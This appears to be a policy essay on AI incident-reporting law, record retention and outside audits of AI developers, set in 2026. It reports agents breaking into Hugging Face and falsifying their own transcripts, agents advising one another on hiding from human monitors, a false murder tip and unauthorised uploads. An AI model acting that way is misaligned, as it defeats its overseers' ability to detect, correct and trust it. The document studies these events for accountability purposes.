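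Fernández Ashman and colleagues raise a similar problem with harm that builds up through many small steps. In a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers split the work into tasks that each looked harmless to Claude. The researchers argue that such a campaign would not clearly be reportable under the draft, because no single task was the incident.

SB 53 raises the same difficulty by requiring the damage to come from "a single incident". Suppose agents carry out ten attacks that each cause $200 million in damage. The total is $2 billion, but if the developer treats them as ten incidents, none reaches the $1 billion threshold. The Hugging Face break-in would be easier to classify, since about 700 agents from one developer attacked the same target. If agents from three developers had caused the damage together, each developer might see too little of it to recognise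 a reportable event.

Deployers mostly fall outside these laws. The National Law Review notes that a business does not become a frontier developer under the RAISE Act just by buying or using another company's AI. If an insurer's AI agent deleted customer records, the frontier AI laws would not require the insurer to report it. The model's developer would have to report it only if the developer discovered the incident and it met the definition of a reportable incident. Data protection and sector rules might still apply to the insurer, but they would apply in the same way if an employee had deleted the records.

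California must give members of the public, including victims and researchers, a way to report critical safety incidents. Its Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but doesn't have to review those from the public. Fernández Ashman and colleagues found no structured way for outsiders to report incidents in the EU's draft guidance on Article 73.

### The federal position in the United States

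No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. A Reuters explainer of 16 September 2026, carried by CNA, lists rules that might apply in a particular case. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data a breach has exposed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

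The securities rule is strict but covers a narrow set of events. The four-day deadline runs from the company's decision that an incident is material, not from the incident or its discovery. The rule does not apply to developers that have not gone public. A false tip to a police website would almost never matter to investors in a large listed company. Reuters concludes that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour in testing if the behaviour involves no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm and no sector rule applies.

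In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the murder tip and its agents' visa applications, the FTC's director of public affairs wrote on X that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that he called this "not optional". He was speaking for the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new AI task force. A post on X can't create a legal duty, but it can serve as a warning to companies that regulators will look unfavourably on delay.

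At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force agreed to develop ways for developers to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, but it did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Two days later its head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. The task force discussed progress on national reporting standards on 12 November, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes that the administration had still not announced a mandatory requirement.

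In September, Congress was also considering a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary ask developers for evidence that they were taking precautions. A federal reporting law could affect California, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of the state's.

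### The voluntary federal definition

The federal government has published a much broader definition of an incident, but only for voluntary use. On 16 October 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued ten practices for developers that train or evaluate agents. The document uses the administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices.

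An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents, acting alone or together, take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The definition requires no injury or minimum damage. A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Developers should voluntarily send information about both to centres at NIST and the NSA after making any reports the law requires.

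The definition excludes actions instructed by the operator or by "any adversarial source". If an attacker hides an instruction in an email and the agent obeys, the resulting damage is not a control incident. This makes sense for agencies that want to study agents departing from their instructions on their own, but for customer use it leaves out a major way agents cause harm.

The table below applies the three definitions to some known types of cases. Except for California's answer on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the rules, because no authority has published a decision on them.

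| Case | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No, according to the state | Yes, as a cybersecurity breach, if the model is covered | Yes |
| German wiki | Probably not | No clear category | Yes |
| False murder tip | No | No clear category | Probably |
| Agent deletes a customer's database unasked | No | Perhaps, as serious harm to property | Yes, if the loss is significant |
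| Agent leaks data after reading a hidden instruction | No | Perhaps, as a cybersecurity breach | No |

The wiki case probably doesn't meet the catastrophic-risk requirement in the Californian definition. The agents advised one another on hiding from human monitors, which looks like deception of the developer, but nothing they did there clearly made mass injury or $1 billion of damage more likely. A duty based on the federal definition would cover both the wiki and the murder tip. It would also produce many more reports, some of them trivial, and companies would argue over what "significant" means.

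In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga criticises the practices for neglecting victims. The criticism is partly fair, because the practices offer little to an organisation that has to work out for itself whether an agent was responsible, as Hugging Face had to in July. But they do tell developers to notify the organisations their agents have affected and to share timelines and transcripts with them.

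### Australia's proposal

Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate to require frontier AI companies operating there to notify the government of incidents "rapidly". A new regulator would enforce the rules. The government called OpenAI's disclosure of the June break-in at the Medicare statistics portal inadequate. A government review of the break-in also recommended considering reports with set deadlines on misaligned behaviour and on cyber incidents involving agents.

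Such reports could cover the kind of event that SB 53 misses, but there is no draft law yet. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not defined a frontier AI company or a notifiable incident, specified how soon "rapidly" means, or set penalties or a start date.

### What the public sees

SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public records law, so a journalist or victim can't obtain one by request. The state may share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which only officials with a specific need to know may read.

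The legislature said it made these reports secret because they could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. That is plausible while a security flaw remains open. But the exemption has no end date, and the reason is less convincing for keeping the whole report exempt years after the company has fixed the flaw.

Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few frontier developers that officials may have to leave out a great deal to stop readers from recognising the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) considers SB 53 a critical first step but says that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

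The European Commission has said little publicly about the wiki report, but it may share some of what it learns with other governments. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which allows this if the Commission and the other government have a confidentiality agreement. American officials could therefore learn from the Commission about an incident at a Californian company that no American law required the company to report.

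No regulator appears to have published a count of the incident reports it has received under these laws. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised agent actions, all from training or evaluations, according to the Mitiga executive. Public sources confirm a report to an AI regulator in only two cases, the Hugging Face break-in and the German wiki, and both reports went to Brussels. Other reports may have been filed confidentially.

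California's first annual report could easily show zero critical safety incidents for 2026, even though an AI developer's agents broke into another company that year. Under the state's reading of the law, the break-in does not count as a critical safety incident.

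## What records must be kept?

A company can report an incident in detail only if evidence of it has survived. The EU AI Act contains the most explicit duties to keep such evidence, but they concern customer use and don't apply yet. Most of the evidence on how long records would need to last comes from developers' own tests.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)

Article 12 of the Act sets out what a high-risk AI system must be able to record. Such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that are relevant for:

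- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or has changed in ways that its original compliance check did not foresee;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, usually its developer.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems' logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out for themselves which events are relevant. The article does not mention prompts, model versions or written reasoning.

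Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, according to the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Data protection law can therefore shorten the six-month minimum. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

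Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. If a software company builds a recruitment agent on another developer's model, the software company is the provider and must keep the logs its system generates. None of the three articles clearly obliges the model's developer to keep its own copy of the messages, so a zero-retention contract could stay in force. If the recruitment system recorded only that it rejected candidate 412 at 10:32, it might be impossible to find out why.

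The articles also don't expressly require anyone to keep logging switched on. But Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, which could include keeping it on.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider can therefore learn of an incident from records it never held, but only if the deployer recognises it.

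### Which agents the duties reach

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, the logging requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The same dates apply to Articles 19 and 26.

An agent that ranks job applicants will need logs, but an ordinary coding agent or office assistant usually won't. If a company sets up a general assistant to rank applicants, the rules may apply to that assistant, and the company may become its provider, with a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

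Article 2 of the amended AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the deployer's duties (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). It also exempts open-source systems unless someone releases them or puts them to use as high-risk systems, so publishing the code of a recruitment agent would not remove the duty to log.

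Even if these articles had been in force, they probably would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face and filled the German wiki, because solving hacking problems and answering test questions are not high-risk uses under the Act.

The American frontier AI laws do little to fill this gap. California's SB 53 requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years. It also requires short incident reports, but a developer could write one without having the transcript. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 don't appear to require developers to preserve agent transcripts either.

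Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. This requirement does not help if the transcript was deleted before anyone recognised the incident. The Code's third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, asked companies to report the chain of events only "as far as it is reconstructable". A company that had deleted most of its records could satisfy that wording with very little detail.

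### The unfinished standards

Article 12 lets providers choose which events to log, so technical standards will largely determine what the logs contain. According to the European Commission, if a provider follows the European standards written for the Act, its system is presumed to comply.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, that covers the technical side of logging, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, that relates it to the Act. Both were unfinished in June 2026, with the international standard in its final draft and the European one out for comment. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses on choosing events, retention and log protection, and is marked as subject to change without notice.

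An older catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), lists 14 June 2027 as the European publication date for the international standard. If that date holds, providers will have 171 days to base their logging on the published text before the first duties apply.

An earlier draft of the international standard gives some idea of its likely contents. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, says that under the draft a system would log routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. The logs would include error codes, failed operations, retries, recovery steps, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft prescribes no fixed format.

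Error details are less useful for agents than for conventional software, where a fault usually produces an error message. An agent can do serious damage without any technical failure. If it deletes the wrong database, the database software will report success.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds:

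- **System factors** are properties that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as an unclear request, an overly powerful tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
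- **Cognitive errors** are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The researchers use this term for visible behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

System factors, context and cognitive errors can all contribute to the same incident. An investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools. Each type of evidence helps test different explanations. The system prompt is evidence about system factors, and the user's prompt is evidence about context. Investigators identify cognitive errors mainly from the model's written reasoning and the sequence of its actions.

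### One deleted database

Suppose a small online shop runs a coding agent on its own server and asks it to remove a test database. The agent deletes the live database, which holds customers' orders, and reports that it has finished. One developer built both the agent and its model, and a cloud company hosts the database. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

The cloud company's log shows that at 14:07 somebody used an engineer's access key, from the shop's server, to delete a database called "shop-db-2". The entry doesn't show whether an agent or the engineer gave the command.

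If the agent deleted the database, at least four cognitive errors could explain it. The agent may have overlooked a label marking the database as live, or read the label and misunderstood it. It may have recognised that the database was live and deleted it anyway as the quickest way to finish. Or it may have meant to delete one table but written a command that deleted everything. All four errors would leave the same entry in the cloud company's log.

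With full records, an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. The agent's transcript contains the same command at the same second, so the agent gave it.
2. The user had asked for the removal of "the test database" without naming it. The cloud service had shown the agent two names, "shop-db" and "shop-db-2".
3. In its written reasoning, the agent assumed that "-2" meant a test copy. None of the files it had opened contained a hidden instruction. This points to an error of understanding, made easier by an unclear request.
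4. The access key allowed the agent to delete any of the shop's databases, although the task concerned only one.
5. The developer's change log shows that an update three days earlier had accidentally removed a step in which the agent asked the user to confirm deletions.
6. The investigator reruns the task on copies of the databases, with the same model version and settings. The agent deletes the live copy in 9 of 50 runs. With clearer names it does so in none of 50. With the confirmation step restored, it asks before deleting in every run.

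The shop can now rename its databases and restrict the key, and the developer can restore the confirmation step. The reruns don't prove that clearer names solve the problem, since 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

The next table assumes a minimal log, which records the time, the account, the command and whether it succeeded.

| Evidence | Most likely holder | In the minimal log? |
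|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Developer | No |
| System prompt | Developer | No |
| Model's written reasoning | Developer, if it stores transcripts | No |
| Change log for the agent's software | Developer | No |
| User's request | Deployer (the shop) | No |
| Files and tool results the agent received | Deployer | No |
| Approvals the user gave | Deployer | No |
| Permissions attached to the access key at 14:07 | Tool provider (the cloud company) | No |
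| Contents of the database before the deletion | Tool provider | No |
| Time, account, command and outcome | Tool provider | Yes |

Without the written reasoning, the investigator would know that the agent deleted the wrong database but not whether the agent had recognised that the database was live. An agent that knowingly destroys live data is a more serious problem than one that misreads a name. Rerunning the agent could partly make up for the missing reasoning, but only if the developer still had the version of the model that the agent used and the investigator knew which version it was.

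Approval records may also be less informative than they look. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough. Many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. If the shop's employee had clicked "approve", an investigator would want to know whether the screen named the database or only asked for permission to continue.

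The AI Act would not require the shop or the developer to keep any of this, because the coding agent is not a high-risk system. For a high-risk agent, a provider could argue that the minimal log covers the relevant events. A regulator could reply that nobody can identify a risk without knowing the model version and the permissions. Article 12 better supports the regulator's reading, since the logs must help identify risks, but it doesn't specify which details they must record to do so.

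Ezell and colleagues recommend much fuller records. By default, developers and deployers would store all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers. They would also keep a change log for each model version and record how the agent gained access to each tool and the tool's state before and after use.

### Is six months long enough?

Six months is much longer than the 30 days developers usually keep API transcripts. A six-month record would still have existed when Anthropic found the false murder tip after 72 days. But when OpenAI discovered that one of its models had uploaded the lake data in October 2025, such a record would have expired 25 to 54 days earlier. If PJ Media's dates for the visa applications are right, Anthropic took about 13 months to find most of them.

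All three cases happened in developers' tests, where the companies still had the transcripts. They don't show how long deployers take to discover incidents in customer use. The table below gives the share of incidents that someone would discover while the record still existed, at two invented discovery rates. As in the earlier retention example, the chance of discovery stays constant over time.

| Retention period | If half of incidents come to light within 60 days | If half come to light within 180 days |
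|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29% | 11% |
| Six months | 88% | 51% |
| One year | 99% | 75% |

Keeping records for more than six months gains little if people discover incidents quickly, but if discovery is slow, a six-month limit loses the records of about half of incidents. For subtle incidents, the true figures are probably worse than those in the table, because an incident that nobody has noticed after six months is likely to be well hidden.

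Six months is the minimum, and an "appropriate" period could be longer. Bias in a recruitment agent might become visible only after a year of hiring decisions, so a provider would have trouble justifying deleting the logs after six months. But the Act does not say how to calculate an appropriate period, and many companies will probably choose the minimum.

### The case against keeping more

EU data protection law generally requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. A recruitment agent's transcripts contain rejected applicants' CVs, and a coding agent may read customers' addresses while repairing a database. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that privacy law and confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from keeping or sharing some logs. But the records can also benefit the people whose data they contain, since a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination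 has a much weaker case without the log.

Keeping transcripts longer also exposes more data in a breach. A company that keeps them for six months holds about six times as much at any moment as one that keeps them for 30 days. Agent transcripts are especially attractive to thieves because they can contain passwords and access keys. Companies can remove keys before storing a transcript and encrypt the rest, but software that searches for secrets will miss some.

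Trade secrets are a better reason for restricting access to records than for deleting them. A developer may not want competitors to see its system prompt or scaffolding, and a customer may have put its business plans into the agent's instructions. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain redacted logs and that companies keep the complete logs for investigators who request them.

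Text is cheap to store, but images can be expensive. If Anthropic's busiest internal platform produces 100 million transcripts a week, the top of the earlier estimate, and each is one megabyte, six months of transcripts would take up about 2,600 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $52,000 a month, a trivial amount for a large developer. Storing 100 megabytes of screenshots per transcript for the same period would cost $5.2 million a month, so a company could reasonably delete the screenshots sooner than the text.

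Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an incident needs further investigation. That would work well for the deleted database. The shop would notice the loss within hours and could ask the developer to preserve the transcript, unless the shop had a zero-retention contract. This approach would not have worked for the lake upload, because nobody suspected anything for months.

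They therefore also suggest storing records for longer from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent makes purchases from a user's account. A company could also vary the storage period by type of data, for example by deleting full transcripts after 30 days but keeping the model version, the permissions and the list of commands for two years. Those details take up little space and contain less personal information, although commands can include names or file contents. In the lake case, a reviewer could still have found the upload from the list of commands, but not the agent's reason for it.

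Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible for customers with zero-retention contracts. They suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse. Such rules do little about accidents, since an honest, carefully vetted customer can still lose a database.

Keeping records longer also gives people more time to alter them. With tamper-evident storage, software calculates a short digital fingerprint for each log entry from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. The company can send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day, so it can't secretly rewrite the whole log. It can also delete an entry's personal data but keep the fingerprint, so the rest of the log can still be checked.

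This protects entries only after the software has stored them, so it would have preserved the false entries that OpenAI's agents put in their own transcripts. To catch a false entry, an investigator needs a second record that the agent can't write to, such as the cloud company's log of the commands it received.

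## What can outside investigators and auditors see?

Even if a company logs everything, outsiders can check its account only against the evidence it shares, voluntarily or because the law requires it. In 2026 several organisations negotiated access to developers' transcripts, staff and unreleased models. Nearly all of this access concerned evaluations, training and internal use. Even the broadest arrangement, METR's with Anthropic, appears to exclude customer data, so outside access has so far revealed little about customer use.

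### What each kind of access can answer

| What the outsider gets | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the company claims, and whether its claims are consistent | Whether the claims are true |
| Unredacted internal reports | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions | What the company left out |
| The model itself | What an agent can do, and how often it misbehaves in a given test | What agents did in real runs |
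| Selected transcripts | What happened in known cases, and what reasoning the agents wrote | How common such cases are |
| Complete logs | How many agents took part, and whether the company missed other incidents | Anything nobody logged |
| Staff interviews | Who knew what, and how staff assembled the data | Anything staff didn't notice |
| Training data and records | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | Who knew about it, and what they decided |

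Suppose a company's monitor flags 40 runs in which agents uploaded files without permission, and the company gives an investigator those 40 transcripts. The investigator can find out how the agents came to upload the files, but not how many other such runs the monitor missed. Complete logs would let the investigator search for those runs. Interviews might show that an engineer had noticed the uploads months earlier, and training records might show that agents had earned higher scores for making them.

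Document reviews are the easiest to arrange. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that disclosing five redacted passages would have had a downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Readers who can't see the redacted passages can at least learn from the reviewer whether they matter. But the company writes the documents under review. In an earlier review, according to METR (2025), much of the evidence Anthropic cited was already in the public version of its report. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

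Outside testers may also get a different version of a model from the one that is released. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early caveat about tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. The caveat was that the testers would have needed the final version, and the chance to train it further, to judge the released model's dangerous capabilities reliably.

### Six days at OpenAI

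After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let Wijk and two colleagues investigate on its premises. Two of the three work for METR, and the other is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. On 29 July 2026 the three agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking evaluation had contributed.

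The agreement excluded several questions from the investigation, including whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. It therefore could not explain why OpenAI let the runs continue after staff had seen agents using a message board in May.

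OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice because their drafts described gaps in the data.

| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | Share of the agents' relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 285 | About 30%, though nobody knew this yet |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Over 90% |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. It used a simpler search for the last visit, selecting every agent that had touched the main message board. The larger set changed both the findings and the confidence in them. The investigators learned only from this set that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. A report based on the first visit would have missed this, and its readers would not have known that 70% of the activity was missing.

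The investigators tested how complete the transcripts were with a method that other auditors could copy. They drew 100 random messages from the message board, which OpenAI had stored separately, and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They found the action for 93 messages. For six more, they found the agent but not the action, and they could not explain the remaining one. The 95% confidence interval for 93 out of 100 is roughly 86% to 97%, which fits their estimate of a bit over 90%. Like capture-recapture, this method uses one record to test another. An agent that took part in the attack without ever using the board could be missing from both.

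About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said its own researchers had no access either. So nobody outside the company could rerun these agents to see whether they would attack again or do something worse under other conditions.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so AI agents did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues say the work would have been infeasible in six days without AI. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents involved, and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check. The investigators report that the analysis agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the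 agents they were reading about. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident they would have noticed any. Repeating a sample of the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check.

OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could publish the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Their summary statement says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

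### Was it independent?

Critics argue that the investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, could redact anything not already public, and can decline to invite anyone after the next incident. Some would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates plane crashes without the airline's invitation.

Wijk and colleagues concede part of this, writing that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders again. These considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

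No law required OpenAI to give outside investigators access. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way, and provided more data when they said they had too little. The investigators call this an excellent precedent. Their report was unflattering to OpenAI, since it described hundreds of the company's agents working together to attack another company.

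The objections apply much more strongly to some findings than to others. The completeness test makes the report good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it isn't evidence of how well OpenAI supervised them, because the agreement excluded that subject. Voluntary access will set a useful precedent only if later investigators get more access, and METR had already published what it thought they would need.

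### What METR asked for and what it got

According to its list of posts, METR published its proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July 2026, the day before the agreement with OpenAI. The table compares the proposal, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what the investigators received.

| METR's proposal | Hugging Face investigation |
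|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | Transcripts covering over 90% of activity on the message board in one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| Run AI classifiers over the training data to look for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
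| Ablations: remove parts of the training data and see how behaviour changes | Outside the scope |

The two missing kinds of evidence about training could show why the agents behaved as they did and whether a planned fix would work. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. By that standard, the work at OpenAI was a good first investigation, but a fuller one is still needed.

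METR obtained better terms from Anthropic for its investigation of Claude's break-ins during hacking tests. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the agreement ran for an initial eight weeks and could be extended. Anthropic gave METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information. This allowed METR to look for a wider pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI.

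Outside investigators need to check what a company has searched as well as what it found. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions after the Hugging Face break-in and found three incidents. It later realised it had overlooked a set of sessions, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. An investigator who received every transcript from the original review would also have missed the fourth incident, and would have needed an independent list of all the tests Anthropic had run to find it.

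### The right to leave without telling anyone

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report, agreed with it on what non-public information could be disclosed, and then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

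Until a company had approved the disclosure of its information, it could leave the pilot for any reason without METR telling the public. An invented example shows how this could distort an industry report. Six companies join, and the assessor measures what share of internal agent activity each one monitors:

| Company | Share monitored | Stays in the report? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes |
| B | 80% | Yes |
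| C | 70% | Yes |
| D | 60% | Yes |
| E | 30% | No |
| F | 20% | No |

The average for all six is 58%. After E and F leave, the published average is 75%, and the assessor can truthfully write that every participant monitors at least 60%. If the report disclosed that two companies had left, without naming them, readers could partly correct for their absence. If readers assumed that neither company monitored more than 60%, they could calculate that the true average is between 50% and 70%.

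Readers can't tell from the four companies named in METR's report how many started the pilot. The option to leave could also have affected the report even if no company left, because an assessor who wants to keep a company involved has a reason not to press too hard. METR says its relationships with the companies influenced both the exit option and its high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. The report also lost a number of interesting details that supported its key claims, and the text doesn't mention every loss. A reader commenting on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

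Fewer companies might join if their exits would be announced, because leaving would be embarrassing. METR may well have learned more from four companies on these terms than it would have from one or two on stricter ones. But stricter terms would have given the public a more trustworthy account, though possibly of fewer companies, and METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and its recommendations for future assessments include clearer disclosure standards.

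### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for months, with access like an employee's, instead of visiting after an incident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as its own risk assessors use, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted content.

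METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, NDTV reports. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes similar categories as grounds for redaction, so METR might be able to see some of this material but not publish it. Either way, a METR report could cover Anthropic's internal agents in detail but include very little about an agent that deleted a customer's files.

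Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
- The middle tier gives them more information and the right to publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- The highest tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. "Independent evaluator" can therefore mean very different things even at one company, so readers of an evaluator's report need to know which tier the evaluator is in.

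Deep access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. On 5 November METR published a report on how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating, which Anthropic describes as separate from the embedded evaluators' work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR also interviewed employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could explain this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's warning that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted.

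Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR had warned about. That is a serious reason to withhold methods that speed up research, but it would rarely justify withholding how many incidents a company's monitors missed, because competitors could copy little from that number.

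### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it will assess | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with redactions |
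| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) | Not described in his account |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inside of the model | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

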